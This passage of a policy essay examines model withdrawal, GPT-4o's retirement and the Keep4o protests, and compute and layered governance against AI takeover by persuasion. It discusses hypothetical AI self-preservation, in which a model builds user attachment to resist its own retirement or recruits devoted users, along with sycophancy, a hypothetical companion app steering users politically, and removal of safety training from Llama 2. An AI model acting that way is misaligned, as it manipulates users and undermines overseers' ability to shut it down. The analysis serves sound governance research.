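The order is also legally doubtful. US rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil as an export to that person's home country. But Fable 5's users only send prompts and receive answers, without seeing the weights or code. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on a Harvard Law Review blog, considers it a considerable stretch to call this a release. The government could argue that a foreign company might copy the model's abilities through distillation. The essay replies that the rules on releases to foreigners in the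 United States exclude machine-readable programs, even though an expert could laboriously reconstruct the original code from them. One company challenged the order in court on June 23.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress in July that no other agencies had reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026). This helps explain how the Commerce Department could act three days after the models' release. Acting that quickly would help if a model were doing serious harm, but it also makes a mistaken or politically motivated order more likely.

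Anthropic complied but objected that a narrow weakness should not be enough to recall a model available to hundreds of millions of people. It said the same standard would stop nearly all new releases by leading developers, because no company can yet make a model's safeguards impossible to bypass. Anthropic does want the government to be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

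### How access returned

On June 26, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 US institutions, including major companies and government agencies, as Albergotti and Smith (2026) reported in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. According to Axios, he reserved the right to change the list at any time. Fable 5 remained unavailable.

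Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Anthropic began restoring general access to Fable 5 the next day. The company had agreed to look for security risks in its models, work with the government on standards for future releases, and report malicious activity. It had also trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon researchers' technique in more than 99 percent of cases but refuses harmless programming requests more often. Some users complained that the restored model performed worse, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

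Anthropic disabled Fable 5 three days after its public release, so people had hardly had time to build their work around it, let alone grow attached to it. GPT-4o's users, by contrast, had been talking to it for more than a year.

### OpenAI removes GPT-4o and brings it back

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024, and it was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. On August 7, 2025, OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) pointed out that there was no notice period. The older models disappeared from each account as soon as it received GPT-5.

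Thousands of users protested within hours. One Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes described how GPT-4o had helped its author through anxiety and depression, according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*. The next day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to bring the model back for Plus subscribers. By August 12 every paying customer could choose it again, and Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal, as VentureBeat reported in *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users*.

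Altman called the sudden removal a mistake. In a post quoted in Daring Fireball's *OpenAI Brings Back Legacy ChatGPT 4o Model in Response to Outcry* (2025), he wrote that people seemed more attached to particular AI models than to earlier technologies, and that OpenAI had been tracking this closely for about a year. The company therefore knew about the attachment before it removed the model, but seems to have underestimated the reaction.

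In September, OpenAI began letting ChatGPT switch to another model partway through a conversation that became emotional or touched on a sensitive subject, even if the user had chosen GPT-4o. Users noticed and protested again, but OpenAI kept the system. This was more selective than removing the model, but a model that gave someone ambitious political advice would not necessarily have triggered the switch.

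### The final retirement

On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. OpenAI (2026) explained that only 0.1 percent of users still chose the model each day and that newer models offered more warmth and more control over their style. For every 100 million daily users, 0.1 percent would be 100,000 people.

Campaigners disputed the figure, arguing that ChatGPT had been moving people to GPT-5 automatically for months and that free users could not select GPT-4o at all. The low share may therefore reflect OpenAI's settings as much as what people wanted. Those settings also show how a company can reduce reliance on a model before removing it. OpenAI made GPT-5 the default, kept GPT-4o available to paying users who selected it, and waited six months.

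The second round of protest was larger, at least on X, but OpenAI did not reverse its decision. Developers could still reach older versions of GPT-4o through OpenAI's API. Some users had already begun building their own replacements (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*). One campaigner was still talking to GPT-4o over live video in October. According to Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026), OpenAI will remove the model from the API on January 14, 2027, more than 17 months after first removing it from ChatGPT.

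Users can become attached to each new model in turn. When OpenAI set a retirement date for GPT-5.6 in November 2026, some users called the change painful and the replacement inferior (Blake, 2026, *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*).

### Who protested and what they did

Two studies examined the campaign, called Keep4o after its hashtag on X. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analyzed 1,482 English posts from the nine days around the first removal. About 27 percent expressed emotional attachment to GPT-4o, and 13 percent described relying on it for work. One user had named the chatbot Rui and felt no other model could be him.

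For *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 posts in 38 languages from August 2025 to March 2026. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37 percent cited trust, emotional support or an ongoing relationship. Only 2.3 percent of the posts that Wu could classify were mainly about alternatives. These percentages are approximate because Wu used GPT-4o mini to sort the posts.

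Both studies cover only people who cared enough to post. The posts Lai studied came from 381 accounts and Wu's from 6,270, a tiny share of ChatGPT's users. The studies show what the most committed users felt, but not how common those feelings were.

*下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, describes the campaign's later history. A petition to keep GPT-4o had 23,930 signatures by October 11. Another, for OpenAI to publish the weights for research, had 472. On February 28, about thirty people held a vigil outside OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco with signs and hundreds of paper cranes.

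These numbers suggest that attachment rarely leads people to do much. But signing took almost no effort, while attending the vigil meant getting to San Francisco, so the drop from thousands to thirty is partly due to how far away people lived. GPT-4o also doesn't appear to have organized anyone. An AI trying to recruit people could contact the most devoted users individually and ask them to do things from home.

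In July a coalition led by an Austrian digital rights group called on OpenAI to publish the weights of GPT-4o's March 2025 version. It argued that OpenAI had rated the model a low risk for hacking, biological weapons and autonomy. But those ratings dated from August 2024, when OpenAI had also rated GPT-4o a medium risk for persuasion. The UK experiments found that the March 2025 version was even more persuasive. If OpenAI published the weights, it could never withdraw that version again.

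### Attachment and intended persuasion

*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model built to respond to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its removal. The warning fits what happened with GPT-4o. Both studies of the campaign against its removal examined public posts rather than conversations with the model, so they could not show whether GPT-4o encouraged the protests, let alone whether it was trying to protect itself.

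The attachment has simpler explanations than a plan by the model. Many people liked its warm style and had talked to it for months about their work and problems. OpenAI's training also contributed. In April 2025 an update made GPT-4o so sycophantic that it praised even plainly dangerous decisions, and the company reversed it within days. A company can produce this kind of influence just by training a model to give answers people enjoy.

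Persuasion would be intended if the AI chose its words to bring about a result it wanted. OpenAI could look for this by checking whether the model had brought up its own retirement unprompted, urged people to campaign, or treated influential users differently. Such evidence would be hard to interpret, because a model that flatters people may also agree that it deserves to be saved. Several lawsuits filed in November 2025 accuse GPT-4o of manipulating users' emotions in long conversations. OpenAI could be at fault for that even if the model had no aims of its own.

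How a company should withdraw a model depends on why users want to keep it. If they have simply become attached, a gradual retirement is kinder and may provoke less resistance. If the model is deliberately building support, keeping it available for another six months gives it more time to do so. A company that can't tell which is happening has to choose between hurting users who depend on the model and leaving a possibly dangerous one running.

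An AI could benefit from users' attachment even if that attachment formed for innocent reasons, because those users would still campaign for the model's return if the developer withdrew it for seeking power.

### What withdrawal leaves behind

Switching off a persuasive model stops it from answering objections, reinforcing opinions as they fade, or recruiting more people. Neither training limits nor chip controls can target one existing model.

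Withdrawing a model could gradually reverse much of its effect on public opinion, because changes of opinion may fade by themselves. In the UK experiments, less than half of the effect of a short political conversation remained after a month. Nobody has measured how quickly beliefs formed over months with an AI companion fade. But withdrawal wouldn't undo what people have already done at the AI's suggestion, such as voting, transferring money or appointing an ally.

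Some of the people a model has persuaded will also want it back. OpenAI agreed to bring back GPT-4o within a day in 2025, when many of the users asking for it were paying customers, but refused in 2026, after most people had moved to newer models. A company might have to withdraw a dangerous model while its users were still most attached to it. Government orders are less exposed to this pressure because customers can't reverse them by canceling their subscriptions, although many of those customers can put pressure on the government as voters.

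Lai found that few protesters talked about moving to another service, because they saw their companion as inseparable from GPT-4o. This makes withdrawal more effective, since the relationship is less likely to continue elsewhere, but it also leaves people with little choice except to fight for the model's return. In Lai's sample, about half of the posts that described the change as forced also claimed that OpenAI had violated users' rights, compared with 15 percent of posts that said little or nothing about losing a choice. Only 31 posts described the change as forced, so the difference is suggestive at best.

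A propagandist who lost access to one chatbot could also switch to another, possibly an open-weight model that no developer can recall. An AI with its own aims would be harder to replace, because a rival model might not share them. Its developer's next model might share them, though, particularly if the company trained it in much the same way or on the old model's answers. Automatically moving everyone to that model, as OpenAI did with GPT-5, would then give it the same audience.

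Withdrawal is easier to justify if the developer can undo it. According to 量子位, Anthropic promised in November 2025 to keep the weights of every publicly released model for as long as the company exists. A company that keeps the weights can switch a model off on suspicion, investigate, and restore it if the suspicion proves wrong. But it must guard the stored weights as carefully as those of a model in use.

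### Noticing gradual influence

The Amazon researchers could show the government exactly what Fable 5 had done, and Anthropic could repeat the test on other models and build a filter to block the behavior. Evidence of persuasion is rarely this clear, because showing that a chatbot's messages changed anyone's mind requires comparing people who received them with people who didn't.

OpenAI caught the problem with the April 2025 update quickly because GPT-4o's behavior changed suddenly and its flattery was absurd. If a model became slightly more manipulative with every update, users would have nothing so obvious to notice. In the eight-week experiment in hidden persuasion, participants became only slightly more suspicious of their chatbot, which suggests that many users would miss the manipulation. But the hidden messages also had little effect, and a campaign strong enough to be dangerous might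 be easier to spot.

Noticing a problem with a model may not be enough to keep it withdrawn. OpenAI had tracked users' attachment to its models for a year and listed less "emotional reliance" among GPT-5's improvements, yet it restored GPT-4o. An employee later wrote on X that GPT-4o was "insufficiently aligned" and that he hoped it would die soon, but OpenAI's retirement notice gave no safety reason.

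Governments could force a reluctant company to withdraw a model, but the order used against Anthropic would be poorly suited to stopping a model that manipulates people. It restricted access by foreigners, and Americans lost the models only because Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality. If it had been able to, a model that was manipulating Americans could have continued to do so. The EU's Code of Practice covers manipulation, but it lets each developer decide when the risk is unacceptable.

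*AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (Levy, Yang and Pelrine, 2026) also includes the people who operate safety controls among the possible targets of AI persuasion.

### Stopping an intrusion or a weapons project

Withdrawing a model immediately stops it from helping with hacking, weapons work or persuasion. These routes differ in what remains afterwards and in who can deal with it.

| Route | What stops | What remains | Who can deal with it |
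|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Conversations with users | Changed beliefs, actions already taken, demands for the model's return | Mainly the people it persuaded and those around them |
| Hacking | New commands from the model | Stolen data, hidden access, malicious code | Security teams |
| Weapons | Advice and new designs | Saved instructions, acquired skills, materials | Police, suppliers and inspectors |

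A long intrusion requires many decisions, so withdrawing the model partway through could end it, but anything the model had already installed would remain. For example, if the software project in AISI's July tests had accepted the model's fake bug fix, switching off the model would not have removed the malicious code. Defenders can search computers for such code, delete it and fix the weakness that let it in. They have no comparable way to find every belief that a chatbot has changed, and a free society shouldn't give them the power to delete people's beliefs.

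Withdrawing a model can also weaken the defense against hacking, as it did in June, when Glasswing partners lost a model they were using for defensive work. Defenders against persuasion rely much less on the model doing the persuading, so withdrawing it mostly hurts ordinary users, some of whom may depend on it for emotional support or to organize their lives.

In a weapons project, the effect of withdrawing a model depends mostly on timing. If the people involved are still choosing a method or struggling with a laboratory problem, they may fail without the model. Once they have saved a working procedure, they no longer need it, but they still have to do the physical work, which gives the authorities more chances to stop them.

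The persuasion route may offer fewer chances of this kind, especially if the AI has worked through human proxies. A politician who rose with an AI's help would keep the office, the allies and the money after the AI was withdrawn. Losing the AI's advice might end the plan if the AI had been doing most of the thinking. Otherwise, removing the politician would take an election, a court or colleagues willing to act, and by then the politician might have the power to order the model switched back on.

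## Compute governance as one defense among several

Specialists in compute governance never expected it to stop every route to takeover. Sastry and colleagues, who made a detailed case for it in 2024, also explained where it would fail and how governments could abuse it. Later work, some of it by the same people, adds protections that apply to the companies using a model, the data centers running it and wider society. The main dispute is whether governments should first try to prevent superintelligence or prepare society for powerful AI.

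### Limits that advocates concede

According to Sastry and colleagues, compute rules work best when a given ability takes a lot of computing, computing is expensive, and the work has to happen in a large data center. All three conditions are weakening as training gets cheaper, and better methods may also let developers split one training run among several smaller sites. Compute rules will therefore gradually become less effective at controlling any fixed level of ability, including the level needed to win a person's trust.

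Some uses already need too little compute for these rules to cover. Researchers removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat with a single chip and $200, after which the model complied with the vast majority of harmful requests. Sastry and colleagues accept that other policies will have to deal with models that need so little hardware. Puri's later simulations of propaganda on old chips are consistent with this view.

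Compute governance can also do harm. Records of what customers run can reveal trade secrets or private matters, and each regulator that collects them is another place they could leak from. Central control over large clusters could help officials suppress dissent or help big companies shape the rules in their favor. Sastry and colleagues are especially wary of off switches built into chips. Criminals or a misaligned AI system might hijack these switches and disable computers that people depend on.

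To limit these harms, they would exempt consumer devices and small clusters. Data-center AI chips were only about 1 in 400,000 of the chips produced in 2022, so the rules would leave nearly all computing alone. They would also reserve compute controls for harms so large that nobody could compensate for them afterward. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024), a shorter version of the argument, adds that "some things are better ungoverned."

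A takeover by persuasion would do enough harm to justify compute controls, but much of the activity leading up to it could run on exempt hardware. Governments could close this gap only by monitoring small users, which the exemption is meant to prevent.

### What Heim expects to come next

Lennart Heim, one of the paper's lead authors, had discussed the end of this approach in the interview *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023). Wiblin feared that within a decade or two a home computer might be able to train a dangerous model. Heim replied that governments and large companies would still have much better models, which they could use for defense. Wiblin imagined AI "sentinels" watching the whole internet and fighting hostile AIs too fast for people to follow. Heim thought defense might be more manual than that, and said he did not have the answers yet.

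Sastry and colleagues end on a similar idea, that society should use the computing it can govern to build defenses against the computing it can't. This approach suits hacking well, because a stronger model can find and fix a software flaw before a weaker one exploits it. It is a poor fit for persuasion, because a defensive system that warned people about what they were hearing would intrude on their privacy and would itself be an official persuader with an enormous audience.

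*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi, Heim and two colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between changing which AI abilities exist or spread and changing society so that those abilities do less damage. The researchers call the second approach adaptation and compare it to building flood defenses as well as cutting emissions. They argue for adaptation mainly because the cost of training is falling. By 2024, 29 organizations had trained models with more compute than OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020. Overseeing ever smaller developers would become impractical and, in their view, undesirable.

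### Abilities gained outside the model

A regulator who could watch every training run would still miss some of what makes an AI capable. In *Position*, a paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) examine abilities that an AI gains without any improvement in the underlying model. They describe most current policy as "model-level governance", meaning measures based on what a particular model can do, such as tests before release and protection of its weights. They exclude export controls on chips from this category. Model-level governance assumes that a model's abilities depend mainly on the compute and data used to train it. The EU's compute threshold and the MIRI treaty's cap rest on much the same assumption.

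Inference gain is the improvement a model gets from using more compute while it runs. A Qwen model with 4 billion weights performed about as well as larger reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3-mini, when it used a technique that combines many attempts at an answer. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several well-known tests by writing 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens.

Systems gain comes from what people build around a model, such as tools, instructions, memory or teams of cooperating copies. Google's Big Sleep combined a language model with a code browser and a debugger, and became the first such agent to find a previously unknown software vulnerability. Once someone publishes how to build such a system, anyone can copy it.

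Asset gain comes from giving a model assets its developer never had, such as classified data, government expertise or special hardware. The gain is hard to estimate because the owners keep these assets secret. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialized data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in training compute would.

All of these gains weaken safety tests done before release, because a developer can't test a model in every system customers will build or with every secret they will supply. Their effects on compute controls vary more. Inference gains require chips, so they make hardware more important after training. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that rapid growth in the compute used to run models would reduce the importance of open weights and of securing closed ones. A stolen model is worth less to a thief who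 can't afford to run it well. Systems and asset gains may need almost no extra hardware, and they may be the larger gains for persuasion. For example, a chatbot that remembers a year of someone's confidences has an advantage that more reasoning could not easily replace.

One objection is that the underlying model still limits what anyone can build on it. Big Sleep and most other striking examples used models at or near the frontier. Goemans and colleagues reply that more people can do dangerous things as widely available models improve, even if the best results still require the best models. This answers the objection well for human misuse. In a takeover, however, the AI itself has to outmaneuver people, so the quality of the best model may matter more than the number of people using weaker ones.

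### A chatbot with a following

Goemans and colleagues propose governing AI at several levels besides the model. To see how this would work against slow persuasion, suppose a small company builds a companion app on another developer's model. It gives the model a memory of every conversation, lets it message users first, and pays for it to reason privately before each reply. After eight months, 200,000 people talk to the app daily, and it has begun steering its most devoted users toward a movement that opposes all limits on AI. The model's developer had tested it in short conversations and found nothing alarming.

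The developer could have done better by asking what a customer with a given budget could get from the model in a given time, a question that Goemans and colleagues say developers increasingly ask. But testing eight months of companionship takes about eight months, unless simulated users turn out to be a good substitute for real ones.

System governance would make the app's company responsible for what it added. The company has the records and access to compare long-term users with similar people who had not used the memory feature, and to check whether the two groups' opinions or behavior were diverging. But regulators would first have to identify this app among thousands of harmless ones, which Goemans and colleagues consider difficult.

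Entity governance covers how an organization makes decisions, through reporting channels, safety committees and, in stricter versions, a license to operate. An employee who noticed that devoted users were adopting the same politics would have someone to tell, ideally someone whose pay didn't depend on how long people used the app. These arrangements can become formalities that don't affect decisions, and they would not cover a devoted user running an open-weight version at home.

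Agent governance limits what an AI may do on someone's behalf and requires it to identify itself. These rules could stop a chatbot from spending money, contacting strangers or coordinating with other AI agents. They would hamper takeover by persuasion less than takeover by hacking, because a devoted user can make payments or organize meetings for the chatbot.

Cloud governance would rely on the company that rents out the chips. It could verify its customers' identities, look for unusual patterns of computing, or scan for signs of misuse, but these checks would reveal little about the chatbot. On the assumptions used earlier for year-long relationships, about four H100s under steady load could generate all the replies, or about 46 if the model generated ten private tokens for every one that users saw. Either number would be an ordinary order for a cloud provider. Scanning the conversations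 would mean inspecting some of the most intimate text people write, and Goemans and colleagues doubt that such monitoring would be legally or commercially workable on the necessary scale. The cloud provider would be more useful later, when a court wanted the app shut down and its owner refused.

Of these layers, the company's own long-term testing has the best chance of catching the problem early, but it depends on a company that profits from attachment. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that critics may find the whole set of layers premature or fragmented, but they would still prepare it now, before model-level tests have clearly failed. They also recommend societal resilience, the ability of communities to cope with shocks and recover, for whatever the other layers miss.

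### The case for resilience

Bernardi and colleagues sort adaptation by when it acts. Society can make a harmful use of AI harder to attempt, make an attempt less likely to succeed, or limit the damage afterward.

| Risk | Discourage the attempt | Limit the first harm | Repair the damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election manipulation | Criminal penalties; proof that account holders are human | Awareness campaigns; records of where media came from | Public investigations; in extreme cases, a new election |
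| Attacks on infrastructure | Agreements to prosecute attackers; better detection of intruders | AI that finds and fixes software flaws | Backup systems; compensation; repair drills |
| Loss of control to AI decision-makers | Limits on automating high-stakes decisions | Human approval; audits; whistleblower protection | Removing harmful AI from its role; shared incident reports |

The election measures mostly target fake media and fake accounts. The companion app would pass all of them because its users are real people who know they are talking to an AI. A new election is a serious remedy that Germany, India, Malawi and Serbia have used, but it requires strong evidence of manipulation, and the same persuaded voters would vote again.

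The measures against loss of control fit the persuasion route better, because they protect decisions regardless of what the people making them have come to believe. Sastry and colleagues mention the locks on nuclear weapons, which require more than one authorized person to open, as a model for approving risky training runs. Requiring the same for military orders, large payments or emergency powers would force an AI to win over several people who could report one another. Such rules would work against a stolen model, a foreign one or a human demagogue, without anyone needing to know in advance which to expect.

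In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call resilience the most neglected part of the defense and want it to become central to AI policy. Because they expect highly capable models to remain widely available, they look for protection beyond aligning models and restricting their spread. They consider advanced AI transformative but expect people and organizations to change more slowly than the technology improves. For that reason, they see institutions as a source of stability, though in need of serious reform. They also announced a nonprofit, STABL, to study what slows AI's effects on society.

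Slow institutions would also obstruct a takeover by persuasion, because an AI's chosen candidate would still have to rise through a party, win elections and get past the courts. But the people who run these institutions can be persuaded. A requirement for human approval, for example, slows a hacker more than an AI that has spent a year befriending the approver.

### The case for prevention

Resilience takes time to build. Gabe and Shimi (2026), in *The Destabilising Effect of Technology*, argue that society can no longer consistently absorb technological shocks. They think people find destructive uses for a new technology sooner than constructive ones, and institutions have to catch up. Bernardi and colleagues raise some of the same objections to their own proposal. Society took decades to act on the dangers of smoking, AI is moving much faster, and some damage may be irreversible. AI's role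 in a harm is also harder to trace than tobacco's.

Resilience is also hard to measure. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) explains that researchers disagree about the term and have to infer resilience from other things, such as the resources and capacities thought to produce it. They choose what to measure by working out how a shock might happen, so they have to guess the route in advance, which upstream controls had seemed to make unnecessary. There is also no way to count the officials who would refuse a trusted AI adviser, as an inspector can count H100s.

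The strongest reason to put prevention first is that resilience might fail completely against a superintelligence. An AI that understood people far better than they understood one another could find the few whose approval it needed, or persuade a government to repeal the safeguards. Kapoor and colleagues call the belief that superintelligence would overcome every such obstacle "technological determinism", and observe that many AI executives share it with the industry's harshest critics. But advocates of prevention need only assume that a superintelligence could overcome the weakest set of safeguards protecting something important.

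The two sides also differ on how soon such an AI might arrive. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended tasks. In their first trials of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading agents wrote. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the trials as models improve, and better results would strengthen the case for prevention.

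Adaptation also competes with controls on AI for attention. A government that believes it can adapt to superintelligence has less reason to accept a halt. Bernardi and colleagues want adaptation to complement controls rather than replace them, and they cite an estimate that 27 percent of climate finance goes to adaptation, which suggests that governments can pay for both. But the attention of the few leaders who could agree to a halt may be harder to divide than money.

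In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that AI companies disclose how they divide their compute, have independent auditors check the figures, and then move compute away from research that makes AI more capable. They estimate that a 15 percent cap on such research from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, by about a year. They say this would most likely not be enough to prevent a takeover, and that governments should therefore use the year to set up something stronger, such as MIRI's treaty.

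Their plan could even create more opportunities for persuasion. In their example, research on capabilities falls from 64 to 19 percent of a company's compute, while serving customers rises from 19 to 51 percent. The company would build its next model more slowly but could run its current chatbots for more people, or let them reason longer before each reply. The share for safeguard classifiers, which screen for misuse, would rise from 4 to 11 percent, but the increase would help against slow persuasion only if the classifiers could recognize it.

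### Shared ground and first steps

In November 2025, two groups who disagree about how fast AI will change the world published their shared views in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Some of them had written AI 2027, a scenario in which AI transforms the world within years. Kapoor and Narayanan had written the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, which predicts slower change, like that brought by electricity or the internet. Both groups agreed that nobody has solved alignment, so AI should not control critical systems on its own. They also supported transparency from developers, independent audits, governments able to track the industry, and a ban on unmonitored AI self-improvement.

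Keeping AI away from critical systems would help less if a person in charge of one did what an AI advised. Audits could help more, provided the auditors tracked how a chatbot's users changed over months as well as testing what the model could do.

Advocates of prevention would first have governments verify how companies use their compute, slow research on more capable models, and negotiate a halt between the United States and China. Bernardi and colleagues would begin by funding better measurement of AI's abilities and risks, letting outsiders test models, and setting up incident reporting. They would also have companies release models in stages to give society time to adapt. Kapoor and colleagues would put more effort into reforming institutions and studying where AI's effects meet resistance.

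A government could start on most of these measures at once. The two camps would disagree when a company asked to train a much larger model. Advocates of a halt would refuse until someone could show that the model would be safe, while those who put resilience first would have to decide how much preparation was enough, with no agreed way to measure it.
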